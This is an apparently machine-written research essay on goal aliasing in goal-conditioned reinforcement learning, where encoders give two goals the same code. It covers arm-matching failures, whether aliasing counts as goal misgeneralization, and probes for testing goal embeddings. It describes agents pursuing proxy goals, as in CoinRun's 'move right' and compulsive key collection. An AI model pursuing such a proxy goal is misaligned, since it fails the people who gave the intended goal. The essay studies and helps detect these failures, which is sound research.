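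Suppose training attached the shared code to the laboratory, and the robot uses the earlier value function with a reward of −1 per step. When the operator asks for the kitchen, the robot heads for the laboratory, and its value estimate rises from about −6.5 at ten steps from the laboratory to −1 at one step, just as it would if the operator had asked for the laboratory. If the policy turns right with 95% probability, the entropy at the junction is about 0.29 bits under both commands, where 1 bit would mean an even choice. An alarm triggered by low value or high entropy cannot pick out the kitchen trips, because in any given state it responds identically to both commands.

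The agent's measured confidence can still fall if training covered both goals. If half the recorded trips went each way at the junction, an imitation policy's entropy there reaches 1 bit. A value function fitted to both goals settles somewhere between their true values, as it did for Whitehead and Ballard's merged states. But confidence falls for the correct command as well as the wrong one, and it can also fall for reasons unrelated to merged goals. Entropy is also 1 bit at a junction where both corridors lead to the right room, and a slippery floor can lower the value of a perfectly encoded goal.

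An agent's confidence can be calibrated overall and still be far off for one goal. Success estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 94% of trips succeed when the agent predicts a 94% chance of success. Suppose 99 of every 100 commands ask for the laboratory and one asks for the kitchen, with success rates of 95% and 5%. Overall success is 94.1%, so a value function that predicts 94.1% for every command is perfectly calibrated across all trips, but its estimate for the kitchen is 89 percentage points too high. This agent would pass a calibration check that pools all goals. If the kitchen became a goal only after training, a check on the training goals would miss the error too. Detecting it requires comparing the outcome with the original command without using the agent's encoder.

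### Reading the code or learning from it

So far the policy has read the goal's code directly, but in many contrastive systems it does not. Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm gives the policy the raw goal and uses the goal encoder only in the critic. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) also keeps the policy's network separate from the encoders. The code then affects behaviour only through the critic's scores. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) describes using these scores in place of a value function while the policy trains.

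A policy that receives the raw goal can in principle behave differently for the kitchen and the laboratory, but the critic can't train it to do so if the two goals have the same code. In that case f(s,a,kitchen) = f(s,a,laboratory) for every state and action, so the critic rates the same actions best for both goals. Any difference in behaviour has to come from elsewhere, such as chance when the critic rates two actions equally, or an additional loss that imitates recorded actions. Imitation can help if it pairs each recorded action with a goal that the same run later reached, because a left turn will then appear with the kitchen's photograph more often than with the laboratory's.

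For nearly equal codes, a policy with the raw goal may be much more sensitive than the bound suggests. In many implementations the policy minimises the average of

α log π(a|s,g) − f(s,a,g),

where α sets how much randomness the training encourages. The ideal solution chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(f/α). If the critic is the negative distance between φ(s,a) and ψ(g), moving the goal's code by ε changes any score by at most ε, and the action probabilities by at most ε/(2α) in total variation. The sensitivity L is then 1/(2α). With α = 0.25 it is 2, the figure used above. With α = 0.01 it is 50, and the bound for 100 steps and ε = 0.001 becomes 5, which rules out nothing. A policy with little randomness could therefore turn a tiny difference between codes into opposite turns at the junction. Real training may not achieve this, because a score difference of a thousandth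 is easily lost among the critic's other errors.

*Direction-Conditioned Policies* compares the two designs on nine simulated tasks. Its policy receives the direction and distance from ψ(current position) to ψ(goal), so equal goal codes give it equal inputs. When only this input differed and both agents collected experience towards the final goal, the code did better on most tasks. On PusherEasy, where a robot arm moves a cylinder to a target, success was 74.2% with the code and 4.4% with the raw goal. On PusherHard it was 69.0% and 28.8%. A policy with the raw goal and a matching number of parameters reached only 4.7% on PusherEasy, so a larger network does not explain the gain. On AntPush, a navigation task with a movable obstacle, the raw goal did better on average, 45.6% to 19.5%, though with wide uncertainty. These experiments measured the benefit of an informative code and did not test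 for merged goals. But they show that withholding the code from the policy can reduce success, and the argument about the critic shows that withholding it does not remove the danger.

### The arm-matching problem

Robot arms provide an example of a value function that rates the wrong outcome as success. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) studied five simulated tasks in which an arm rearranges objects to match a goal image. In one of the hardest, the arm must push a block out of the way and then open a drawer. The agents learned from about 250,000 recorded steps of separate skills, such as pushing a block or opening the drawer. None of the recordings showed a whole task, so the agents had to combine the skills.

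Earlier methods often moved the arm to its position in the goal image but left the block where it was. Zheng and colleagues call this the arm-matching problem. The goal image specifies positions for both the arm and the block, but the agent behaves as if its goal were to have the arm in that position and the block where it started. That goal is much closer, since the arm can reach it without touching anything.

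The researchers compared the values two agents gave to an image in which the gripper was in the right place but the block was not. One agent, GC-IQL, uses implicit Q-learning to learn values for goals from recorded data. In this test it used features from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. GC-IQL gave the image a high value, as if the robot had nearly finished, while the researchers' own agent, stable contrastive RL, gave it a low one.

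To deal with the block, the arm first has to leave its goal position. During a successful run, stable contrastive RL's values rose throughout, while GC-IQL's values fell as the arm moved away and rose as it came back. A policy that chooses actions by GC-IQL's values has no incentive to move the arm from its goal position, and staying there counts as success by the agent's own measure.

This illustration is clear, but it consists of one image and one run, so it doesn't show how often GC-IQL matched the arm and ignored the block. The researchers also rescaled each agent's values to a common range, so readers can compare the shapes of the values but not their absolute levels.

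### How stable contrastive RL avoided it

Zheng and colleagues kept the contrastive loss but changed how the networks learn from it. They used a small image network followed by wide layers, normalised the activity within each layer, randomly cropped the images and trained on large batches of 2,048 examples. They also started the encoders' final layers with weights no larger than 10⁻¹², so that all codes began close together. On a simpler drawer task, success rose from 33% with a more usual range of starting weights to 82% with these tiny ones.

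They suspect the method works because a contrastive loss concentrates on difficult mismatched pairs. During training, the loss pushes a mismatched goal's code away from φ(s,a) with a weight equal to the probability the critic assigns to the pair being a match. A mismatched pair rated at 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one rated at 0.01. If the critic attends only to the arm, it should give a high rating to a goal image with the arm in the right place and the block in the wrong one. Larger batches are more likely to contain such images.

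The original version of contrastive RL also struggled on these tasks, so the loss alone was not enough. With the changes, the method matched or beat every earlier one on four of the five tasks. It fell short on the fifth, where the block may have hidden the drawer handle from the camera. On a real robot, it succeeded in six of ten trials at moving a spoon and six of ten at pushing a can, while GC-IQL and an imitation method made no progress. All three did about equally well at reaching for a toy eggplant, which mostly requires putting the arm in the right place. This pattern fits the arm-matching explanation, although the experiments did not separate arm matching from other causes of failure.

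Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) had already presented a more direct remedy in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*. They trained a network to estimate how many steps separate the current camera image from a goal image. They expected such a network to give too much weight to the arm because the arm's position predicts the distance so well. The robot controls its arm directly and moves it at every step, while objects move only when something touches them. This may also explain why the arm's part of the goal takes precedence.

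To fix this, they chose mismatched goals in which the arm's joints were in nearly the same position as in the current image, so the network could not rely on the arm and had to use the objects. They used the joint angles only to select training examples, and the network still received only images and actions. *Latent Plans for Task-Agnostic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used the same kind of example.

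Tian and colleagues tested the remedy by comparing training with and without the special examples. On simulated tasks that involved pushing an object, success was consistently higher with the examples, especially on the harder tasks where the arm had to push the object and then withdraw. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the two value comparisons, because the researchers changed the training examples and kept the same planner. The full system also closed a real drawer in seven of ten trials. A planner that compared images pixel by pixel never closed it, and matching the arm's position is not enough to do so. However, the remedy made the network less precise about where the arm itself should end up.

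### Encoder or value function

Arm matching may not be goal aliasing in the strict sense, which requires the encoder to give nearly equal codes to two goal images that differ only in the block's position. The codes could instead differ, and the value function could be insensitive to the difference. The policy would learn the same wrong behaviour in both cases.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GC-IQL's features ignore the block, but another of their experiments implies that the VAE code held some information about it. They moved in a straight line from the VAE code of a starting image to that of a goal image and looked up the nearest real image at each point. In these images, the block moved towards its goal position, though sometimes without the arm touching it. The value function may therefore have discarded the information about the block.

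Changing the features did not show where the information about the block is lost. Stable contrastive RL did worse with the VAE features than when it learned its own, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant detail in the VAE features. PTP, an earlier method that plans through intermediate goals, did worse without them. The agent might also encode the goal correctly but fail to register where the block is now. A network that estimates a distance from two images, like that of Tian and colleagues, may not have a separate goal code to inspect. Comparing the codes of two goal images that differ only in the block, and then swapping those codes, would help to locate the loss.

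No later study appears to have repeated the value comparison. The cylinder-pushing tasks in *Direction-Conditioned Policies* do not test it, because their goals specify only the object's position and include no arm position to match.

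## Whether goal aliasing is a case of goal misgeneralization

When an operator asks a robot to go to the kitchen and it drives smoothly to the laboratory, the error closely resembles goal misgeneralization. Whether it counts as a case depends on how the two goals came to share a representation, and to some extent on how goal misgeneralization is defined.

### The definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent trained on a reward R earns little of it in a changed environment, because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

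To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent took. Either an agent with some goal produced the path, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule that chooses each action from the current observation alone. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its paths,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The left-hand side averages the path's probability over many possible goals, and the right-hand side averages it over many possible rules. Langosco and colleagues tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that moved at random unless they crossed a memorised route.

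*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that applies to any learning system. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the test setting, it is capable of the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour does fit some other goal. Behaviour fits a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. A model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Langosco and colleagues do not require the agent to be capable of the intended goal, and this difference matters for aliasing.

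Between them, the two definitions give four conditions:

- The agent does well in training.
- Something changes between training and use.
- The agent keeps its skills after the change. For Shah and colleagues, these must include the skills that the intended goal requires.
- The agent's behaviour fits an identifiable goal other than the intended one.

Some descriptions of goal misgeneralization are much looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, a description that would cover most aliasing.

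### CoinRun and the keys

CoinRun is the standard example, and it meets the conditions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it but still dodged the obstacles, so they had kept their skills.

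The researchers made the end wall permeable to identify the other goal more exactly. If the agent's goal had been the wall, it should have stopped there. It went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that its goal was to move right. Shah and colleagues repeated the main experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by running into them.

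When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

The other relevant experiment takes place in a maze with keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

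*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a milder form of the same behaviour. A key that opened nothing still influenced how a language-model agent moved through a grid.

### What training leaves open

In CoinRun, nothing in training distinguishes "get the coin" from "move right". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution.

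Ambiguity is harmless if the two objectives always favor the same policies. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that under some new distribution every policy that is best for Ũ does very poorly on U. They prove that if both conditions hold, a training method that does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in training may produce one that misgeneralizes its goal. The result does not show how likely this is.

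Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to be exactly optimal in training, which real networks rarely are. Not every accepted example involves strict ambiguity, either. In the maze with keys and chests, an agent that cared only about keys would have no reason to open a chest, so the two objectives have different best policies even during training. Ambiguity is still a useful test for aliasing because it separates errors that training could have corrected from errors it could not detect.

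### A new goal with an old goal's code

In the earlier case, the robot never saw a photograph of the kitchen in training, and its encoder gives such a photograph the laboratory's code. The robot reached its training goals 95% of the time, and when the operator asks for the kitchen, it now drives to the laboratory 95% of the time.

All of Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization hold. The robot did well in training, the kitchen command is new, and the robot still travels to the laboratory as skilfully as it did in training. Its skill is guaranteed because the kitchen and laboratory commands have the same code. The intended objective is to reach the room in the photograph, while the behavioural objective is to reach the trained room that has the same code. The two objectives agree for every photograph in the training set.

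The environment is also ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense, though for a rather trivial reason. The kitchen photograph never occurred in training, so no response to it could have affected the robot's training score. An objective that rewards going to the storeroom when shown that photograph, or standing still, would be just as compatible with training. In CoinRun, by contrast, only the coin earned a reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end, so the agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the right-hand end.

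This is a recognisable failure because the encoder gives the new goal the same representation as an old one. An experiment by Brown and Young comes fairly close to this. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training.

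The agents could have behaved erratically, since training had never asked them to choose between two such objects. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the probability of preferring object A to object B was

σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents tended to choose objects that shared features with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

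So an agent can systematically treat an unfamiliar object as a substitute for the trained one. But these agents had no goal input, and both objects were in view. The experiment therefore shows which new objects an agent will accept in place of its goal, but not whether a goal encoder would confuse commands for different objects.

### Two trained goals with one code

Suppose that both the kitchen and the laboratory were training goals and the encoder merged them anyway. If the two commands are equally common, the robot succeeds on at most half of them, so it fails the first condition. The error appears without any change in the environment. Training was also unambiguous, because every wrong turn under the kitchen command lowered the training score. This is an ordinary failure to learn the task, although the robot drives as competently as in the previous case.

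Goal aliasing is harder to classify when one of the commands is rare. In the earlier example, one command in a hundred asks for the kitchen, and the robot succeeds on 95% of laboratory commands and 5% of kitchen commands, so its training average is 94.1%. If half of the commands ask for the kitchen after deployment, the average drops to 50%. Judged by averages alone, the robot did well in training and badly after a shift, as the definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

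Shah and colleagues count a case that looks a little like this as goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to learn the right goal, since the agent never received a reward for collecting a shield.

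Their agent, however, behaved well in the situations it was trained on. The robot succeeded on 5% of kitchen commands in training and still does after deployment. Only the number of people asking for the kitchen has changed. It seems better to say that the robot never learned the kitchen command and that this didn't show in the training average.

### Goals that come apart after training

The closest match to CoinRun is a pair of goals that the agent never had to distinguish during training. "The kitchen" and "the room with the coffee machine" were the same room, so the encoder gave both commands one code. This was harmless and arguably correct until someone moved the coffee machine to the laboratory.

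The robot now meets every condition in Langosco and colleagues' definition. It did well in training, the building has changed, it still drives well, and it will go to the wrong room for one of the commands. It will fail to find the coffee machine if it learned to follow the route to the kitchen, or fail to find the kitchen if it learned to look for the machine. Training did not distinguish between these objectives, just as CoinRun does not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

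Goal aliasing differs from the CoinRun case in one important way. An agent in CoinRun could have learned to pursue the coin, and the levels with random coins show that the same kind of agent can do so. But once the encoder has merged two commands, no policy that reads only the code and the state can serve both. Friedl and colleagues showed that training *may* produce an agent with the wrong goal, whereas a merged code guarantees an error on at least one command, and chance in training affects only which command that is.

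The earlier example of the lift also fits, though less clearly. During training, the robot could not affect which floor the lift took it to. Its best policy was the same for both landings, so training did not distinguish between them. Chance limited its success rate, but no other policy would have done better, which is what Friedl and colleagues' definition requires. After engineers let it press the buttons, a robot with one code for both landings might always press the button for the third floor, which would be a clear alternative goal. It might instead press a button at random, and then its behaviour would fit only the goal "reach some landing". Shah and colleagues look for examples in which the agent performs a non-trivial task almost perfectly, and reaching some landing hardly qualifies.

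The table compares the three kinds of aliasing with CoinRun.

| | CoinRun | New goal with a trained goal's code | Two trained goals with one code | Goals that come apart after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training performance | Yes | Yes | No, unless a rare command hides the error | Yes |
| What changes | The coin's position | The command | Nothing needs to | The environment |
| Retained skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
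| Identifiable other goal | The right-hand end | The trained goal | One of the two, or a mixture | Usually one of the two |
| Training leaves the goal open | Yes | Yes, completely | No | Yes |

### When the scene chooses the goal

A policy can also do well in training on two goals that share one code if another input indicates which goal is meant. Suppose all the kitchen commands came in the morning and all the laboratory commands in the afternoon. The policy could then use the light in the camera image to turn left in the morning and right in the afternoon, and it would reach the correct room 95% of the time even though both commands have the same code.

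In the notation of the earlier imitation example, the share p(g|s,z) of recorded trips that belonged to goal g depends on the state s as well as the code z. Here, the state alone determines which goal a recorded trip had. The agent goes wrong when someone asks for the kitchen in the afternoon. The pair is therefore another example of goals that training gave the agent no reason to separate, even though both were in the training set and required different turns.

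Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the researchers could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the choice. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, and they call this implicit goal conditioning.

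Implicit goal conditioning lies between CoinRun and goal aliasing. In CoinRun, the agent receives no command and has to infer its entire goal from training and from what it sees. An aliasing agent receives a command, but its encoder loses part of it. The agent can then use features of the scene to infer the missing part, sometimes correctly. Scene features can also override the goal code even when the encoder keeps it distinct, which would be conditioning neglect. An effect of the light on the robot's destination therefore does not by itself show that the encoder has merged the kitchen with the laboratory.

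### One wrong pair or one wrong goal

The CoinRun agent had a single proxy and moved right in every level, wherever the coin was. An aliasing agent, by contrast, may carry out nearly all of its commands correctly.

Suppose the robot knows 20 rooms, all equally common in commands, and usually goes to the laboratory when told to go to the kitchen. If it succeeds on 5% of kitchen commands and 95% of commands for each other room, its average success rate is 90.5%. That is too high to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires low reward after the change. On kitchen commands alone, however, the robot fails almost every time, so it misgeneralizes its goal there. Friedl and colleagues' definition allows for this because it always refers to particular new distributions, and a distribution of only kitchen commands is a legitimate choice.

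The robot's overall goal is also odd. "Move right" is short and predicts what the game agent will do in any level, but the best description of the robot's goal is something like "go to the room in the command, except that kitchen means laboratory". When the command is to go to the kitchen, the robot's goal on that trip is clearly to reach the laboratory, but across all its commands it looks more like an agent with the intended goal and one wrong entry in its list of rooms.

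This may be why the usual distinction between goals and capabilities fits goal aliasing awkwardly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that propose their own targets and then try to reach them. On that reading, capability misgeneralization concerns how competently the agent reaches its targets, and goal misgeneralization concerns whether the targets are valid. The laboratory is a valid target because it exists, the robot can reach it, and the operator asks for it on other days, so it is wrong only for today's command.

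### Misreading a goal as a failure of perception

The main objection to calling goal aliasing a form of goal misgeneralization is that the robot has only misread its instructions. On this view, its goal was always to reach the room in the command. Its encoder is part of its perception, so being unable to tell two photographs apart is a lack of capability.

The existing examples seem at first to support this. Langosco and colleagues illustrated capability failure by changing the contrast of their agent's images. Shah and colleagues did so by turning their agent's images upside down, after which it got stuck near the top of the map. The formal treatment by Friedl and colleagues also seems to support this, since their account of honest answers assumes that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. Their agent receives a question as one of its inputs, so if it encoded two different questions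 identically, it would violate that assumption before it began to answer.

But the definitions concern behaviour, regardless of where the fault lies. Shah and colleagues' agent counts as a capability failure because it got stuck. If the upside-down images had led it smoothly to some other destination, its behaviour could have met their definition of goal misgeneralization. They also suggest that some image classification errors can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, such as when a classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow labels any animal in snow as a wolf. An image classifier only interprets its input, so a fault in perception cannot by itself rule out goal misgeneralization.

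One of Langosco and colleagues' examples turned out to depend on perception. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. It seemed to have learned to pursue the colour, though the designers might have wanted it to pursue the shape.

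Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. Digital images store separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could detect the yellow line through either its red or its green values. Against a black background, an agent that relied on green would find the yellow gem easily but could not detect the red line. As this predicts, agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second, so reliance on green is only part of the explanation.

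The colour an agent relied on could change with the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek still describe the behaviour as goal misgeneralization, although they trace much of it to how the agents detect the object. Goal aliasing, in which an encoder merges two goals, seems to be the same kind of failure.

The objection is stronger against Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to be capable of the intended goal. Their example is an assistant that books flights by weighting three features: price, number of stops and whether any flight is at night. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, since changing a weight would be enough, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

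A robot with exactly equal codes for the kitchen and the laboratory also lacks a feature. If engineers may tune only the policy, the robot cannot learn to respond differently to the two commands, so by this definition it has a capability failure. If they may also tune the encoder, a few examples could be enough to separate the codes, in which case the robot has misgeneralized its goal. If the codes are only nearly equal, tuning the policy might be enough, because the policy could learn to amplify the small difference. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it does not specify which parts of a system engineers may tune.

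There is also a practical reason to treat aliasing as closely related to goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses an agent that plans with a world model and a reward model. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but it may make matters worse if the reward model is systematically wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

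The robot behaves the same way. If better driving raises its success at reaching the laboratory from 95% to 99%, its best possible success rate on kitchen commands falls from 5% to 1%. Most capability weaknesses do less harm as the rest of the agent improves, but this one causes failures more consistently.

### Goals that observers ascribe

A more general objection applies to all talk of an agent's goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. They also see problems with looking for goals inside a network.

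Part of their argument is about how finely an observer describes a goal. A player who wins a tennis match may have wanted only to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the victory fits both. A robot that drives to the laboratory may likewise be trying to reach the laboratory, the first door on the right, or the nearest room with a bench. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behaviour, and that their formal test requires a prior over possible goals, which is generally hard to define.

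Goal aliasing is less exposed to this problem than CoinRun is, because the operator can give the other command. An observer only needs to compare the robot's trips under the kitchen command with its trips under the laboratory command from the same starting points, without deciding what the robot is really trying to do when it drives to the laboratory. If the two sets of trips are alike, any goal that explains one explains the other equally well.

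This comparison is informative only where the two commands call for different actions. As Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wanders at random may behave identically in a maze with no cheese, since no route is better than any other. Similarly, the robot's actions in the lift had no effect on the floor it reached during training, so it would have behaved the same way under both commands whatever its encoder did. Even where the commands call for different actions, matching trips could come from a policy that ignores its goal input.

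## Testing whether goal embeddings preserve identity

To find out why a robot makes the same trips under two commands, a tester has to examine the robot's goal codes as well as its behaviour. The most useful property to check is identity, meaning whether the tester can tell from the code alone which goal the agent received.

The action-sufficiency condition of Hyeon and colleagues asks only for the information that affects the right action, but checking it requires knowing the right action in every state. Checking identity requires only a list of goals and their codes. It also limits how badly action sufficiency can fail, because

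I(A; G | S, Z) ≤ H(G | Z),

where H(G|Z) is the average uncertainty about the goal, in bits, that remains for someone who has the code. If it is zero, the code has lost nothing that a policy could need. If it is above zero, some goals share a code, and the tester still has to ask whether they need different behaviour.

### Exact, learned and random codes in a maze

Many goal encoders aim to capture more than identity, in particular how far each goal is from other places. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much a perfect code of this kind would help. They used dual goal representations, which describe a goal by its distance in steps from a set of K landmarks:

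φ(g) = [d(a₁,g), …, d(a_K,g)].

If the landmarks in the office are the charging dock, the junction and the storeroom, the kitchen's code might be (10, 6, 11) and the laboratory's (7, 3, 2). A network normally has to estimate these distances from data. The researchers used a simulated maze with a known layout, so they could calculate the distances exactly and replace the estimates without changing anything else about the agent.

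The main test was antmaze-large, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a large maze. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. One agent, GCIVL, learns a value function from these runs and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that score higher under the value function. It succeeded on 30.0% of trials with exact distance codes and 32.2% with learned ones.

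The researchers then gave every cell of the maze a code made of 256 random numbers. The codes identified the goal's cell but contained no information about its location, and their rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004. With these codes, GCIVL succeeded on 31.9% of trials. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate between random and exact codes ran from −4.9 to +8.8 points, so the experiment does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

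Gradually damaging the exact codes had little effect either. In one series, Sakib and colleagues added noise only to the largest distances. At the strongest setting, the codes still ranked nearby goals almost perfectly but tended to rank distant ones in reverse. GCIVL's success fell by 6.4 points and a contrastive agent's by 5.1, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also compared exact with learned codes across five mazes and two algorithms. Of the nine results, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact codes and one favoured the learned codes.

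Sakib and colleagues conclude that these agents extracted little more from the goal than its identity. Their study is good evidence that the agents relied little on the distances, but weaker evidence that they relied on identity, because no condition merged goals from different parts of the maze. The support for that second claim comes from the earlier argument about equal codes.

Preserving identity is also not enough for good performance. GCIVL reached only 15.7% with the raw goal as input, even though that input fully identifies the goal. The reason is unclear, but only two of the 29 numbers in each observation in this task give a position, so the network may have had trouble extracting it.

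Distances may become useful if the policy processes them differently. GCIVL normally concatenates the state and the goal code. The researchers replaced this with cross-attention in both the policy and the value function, so that the current state determines which landmarks to read. Success rose to 63.2% with exact codes but only to 36.1% with learned ones. They do not report results for random codes with this design, so the finding that identity is enough may hold only for concatenation.

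A low score does not always mean the goal encoder is at fault. In this study, the agents failed mostly because of how they represented their own position. Random codes did not improve success when the researchers used them to represent the goal, but raised it by about 40 percentage points when used to represent the agent's position. Encoding that position with sine and cosine functions raised success from 32.2% to 83.9%.

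These findings all concern navigation with numerical observations. Sakib and colleagues tested random goal codes in one maze with one algorithm and did not test camera images. Cross-attention did not help with two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

### Why a distance probe reveals so little

Sakib and colleagues found that they could not measure the quality of the maze codes by training a probe, here a small network, to predict distances from the codes. On antmaze-large, the probes scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether they were given the raw goal, a random projection of it or a learned code.

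Each place in the maze has fixed distances to every other place, so a probe that can recognise the goal can learn those distances during its own training. The probe's score therefore does not show whether the code contained the distances or the probe supplied them.

Sakib and colleagues avoided the problem by using a formula with nothing to train:

d̂(s,g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ,s) + φᵢ(g)].

For each landmark, the formula adds the robot's distance from the landmark to the landmark's entry in the goal code, then takes the smallest total. If the robot is 4 steps from the junction and the kitchen's code has a 6 for the junction, the route through the junction takes 10 steps. On exact codes with a landmark in every cell, the result matched the true distance to within rounding error. On random codes, the result is meaningless, as expected.

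A high distance score suggests that the encoder has not merged many goals that are far apart, since no probe can predict two different distances from the same code. But the score tests identity only indirectly, and an average can hide a few merged pairs.

### Comparing codes pair by pair

The simplest direct test is to measure the distance between the codes of every pair of goals that need different behaviour. The raw distances mean little on their own, but they can be compared with how much the code varies between photographs of the same room. If the codes of kitchen photographs taken at different times of day are typically 0.02 apart, an average gap of 0.01 between the kitchen and the laboratory is worrying. The distances can also be compared with the gap between goals that the policy already handles correctly, such as the kitchen and the reception desk.

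This test is quick and, unlike a summary such as effective rank, identifies particular pairs. But it treats every direction in the embedding space alike. Changes in lighting may move the codes a long way in directions the policy ignores, while the difference between two rooms may be small but consistent in a direction the policy uses.

Looking at nearest neighbours avoids choosing a threshold. AliasBench, the robot benchmark that *IntentVLA* introduced, uses this method on camera frames. In one of its tasks, a robot moves a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and later back to the plate, so a frame of the gripper holding the bread could come from either half of the task. *IntentVLA* embedded frames from such ambiguous moments with a vision-language model, found the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many came from moments with a different intended next move.

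This is the source of the 49.7% average mentioned earlier. A second vision-language model gave 51.3%, so the result does not seem specific to one embedding. Frames with a different intent were typically almost as close as frames with the same intent, and the gap never exceeded 0.003 in cosine distance. For tasks that go back and forth, the researchers searched within the same run but required neighbours to be at least 20 frames away, because the frames just before and after would otherwise have filled the list of neighbours.

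The ambiguity seems to have affected control. A policy that saw only the current frame completed 9.0% of the tasks, while IntentVLA, which also encodes recent frames, completed 45.8%. The nearest-neighbour figure does not measure success, and it came from a general-purpose model, not the policies under test.

AliasBench measures whether observations look alike, but its method can easily be applied to goals. A tester could embed 50 photographs of the kitchen and 50 of the laboratory with the robot's own goal encoder. If the encoder separates the rooms, nearly all of a kitchen photograph's nearest neighbours in the embedding space will be other kitchen photographs. If it merges the rooms completely, about half will show the laboratory.

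### The identity probe

An identity probe is a classifier that predicts which goal an embedding represents. The tester embeds many photographs of each room, trains the probe on some of the embeddings and tests it on the rest. With only one photograph per room, the test would be uninformative, because the probe could memorise the ten vectors even if they barely differed.

It helps to train the same kind of probe on the photographs. If the probes can distinguish the rooms using the photographs but not the codes, the encoder has probably lost the difference. If they fail on both, the photographs may be ambiguous or the probes may be too weak.

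Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own training rather than from what the embedding encodes. The tester trains the same probe to predict arbitrary labels. For a distance probe, the tester could give each room a random number in place of its distance. A powerful probe would learn the random numbers too, since it only needs to identify the room, so its distance score would be poor evidence that the embedding encodes distance.

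An identity probe can predict random room labels only if the rooms have different codes, so success on this test is a good sign. The probe should fail when the random labels are assigned to separate photo sessions instead of rooms. If it can predict those labels for the test photographs, the test photographs are probably too similar to the training photographs, perhaps because both sets contain frames from the same video.

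Held-out goals test whether the encoder can separate rooms it never saw in training. The robot gave an unfamiliar kitchen the laboratory's code, and a probe that covers only training goals would miss that error. Because a probe that chooses among ten room names cannot identify an eleventh room, the tester can instead train a probe to classify whether two codes belong to the same room. After training on pairs from some rooms, this probe can compare pairs from others.

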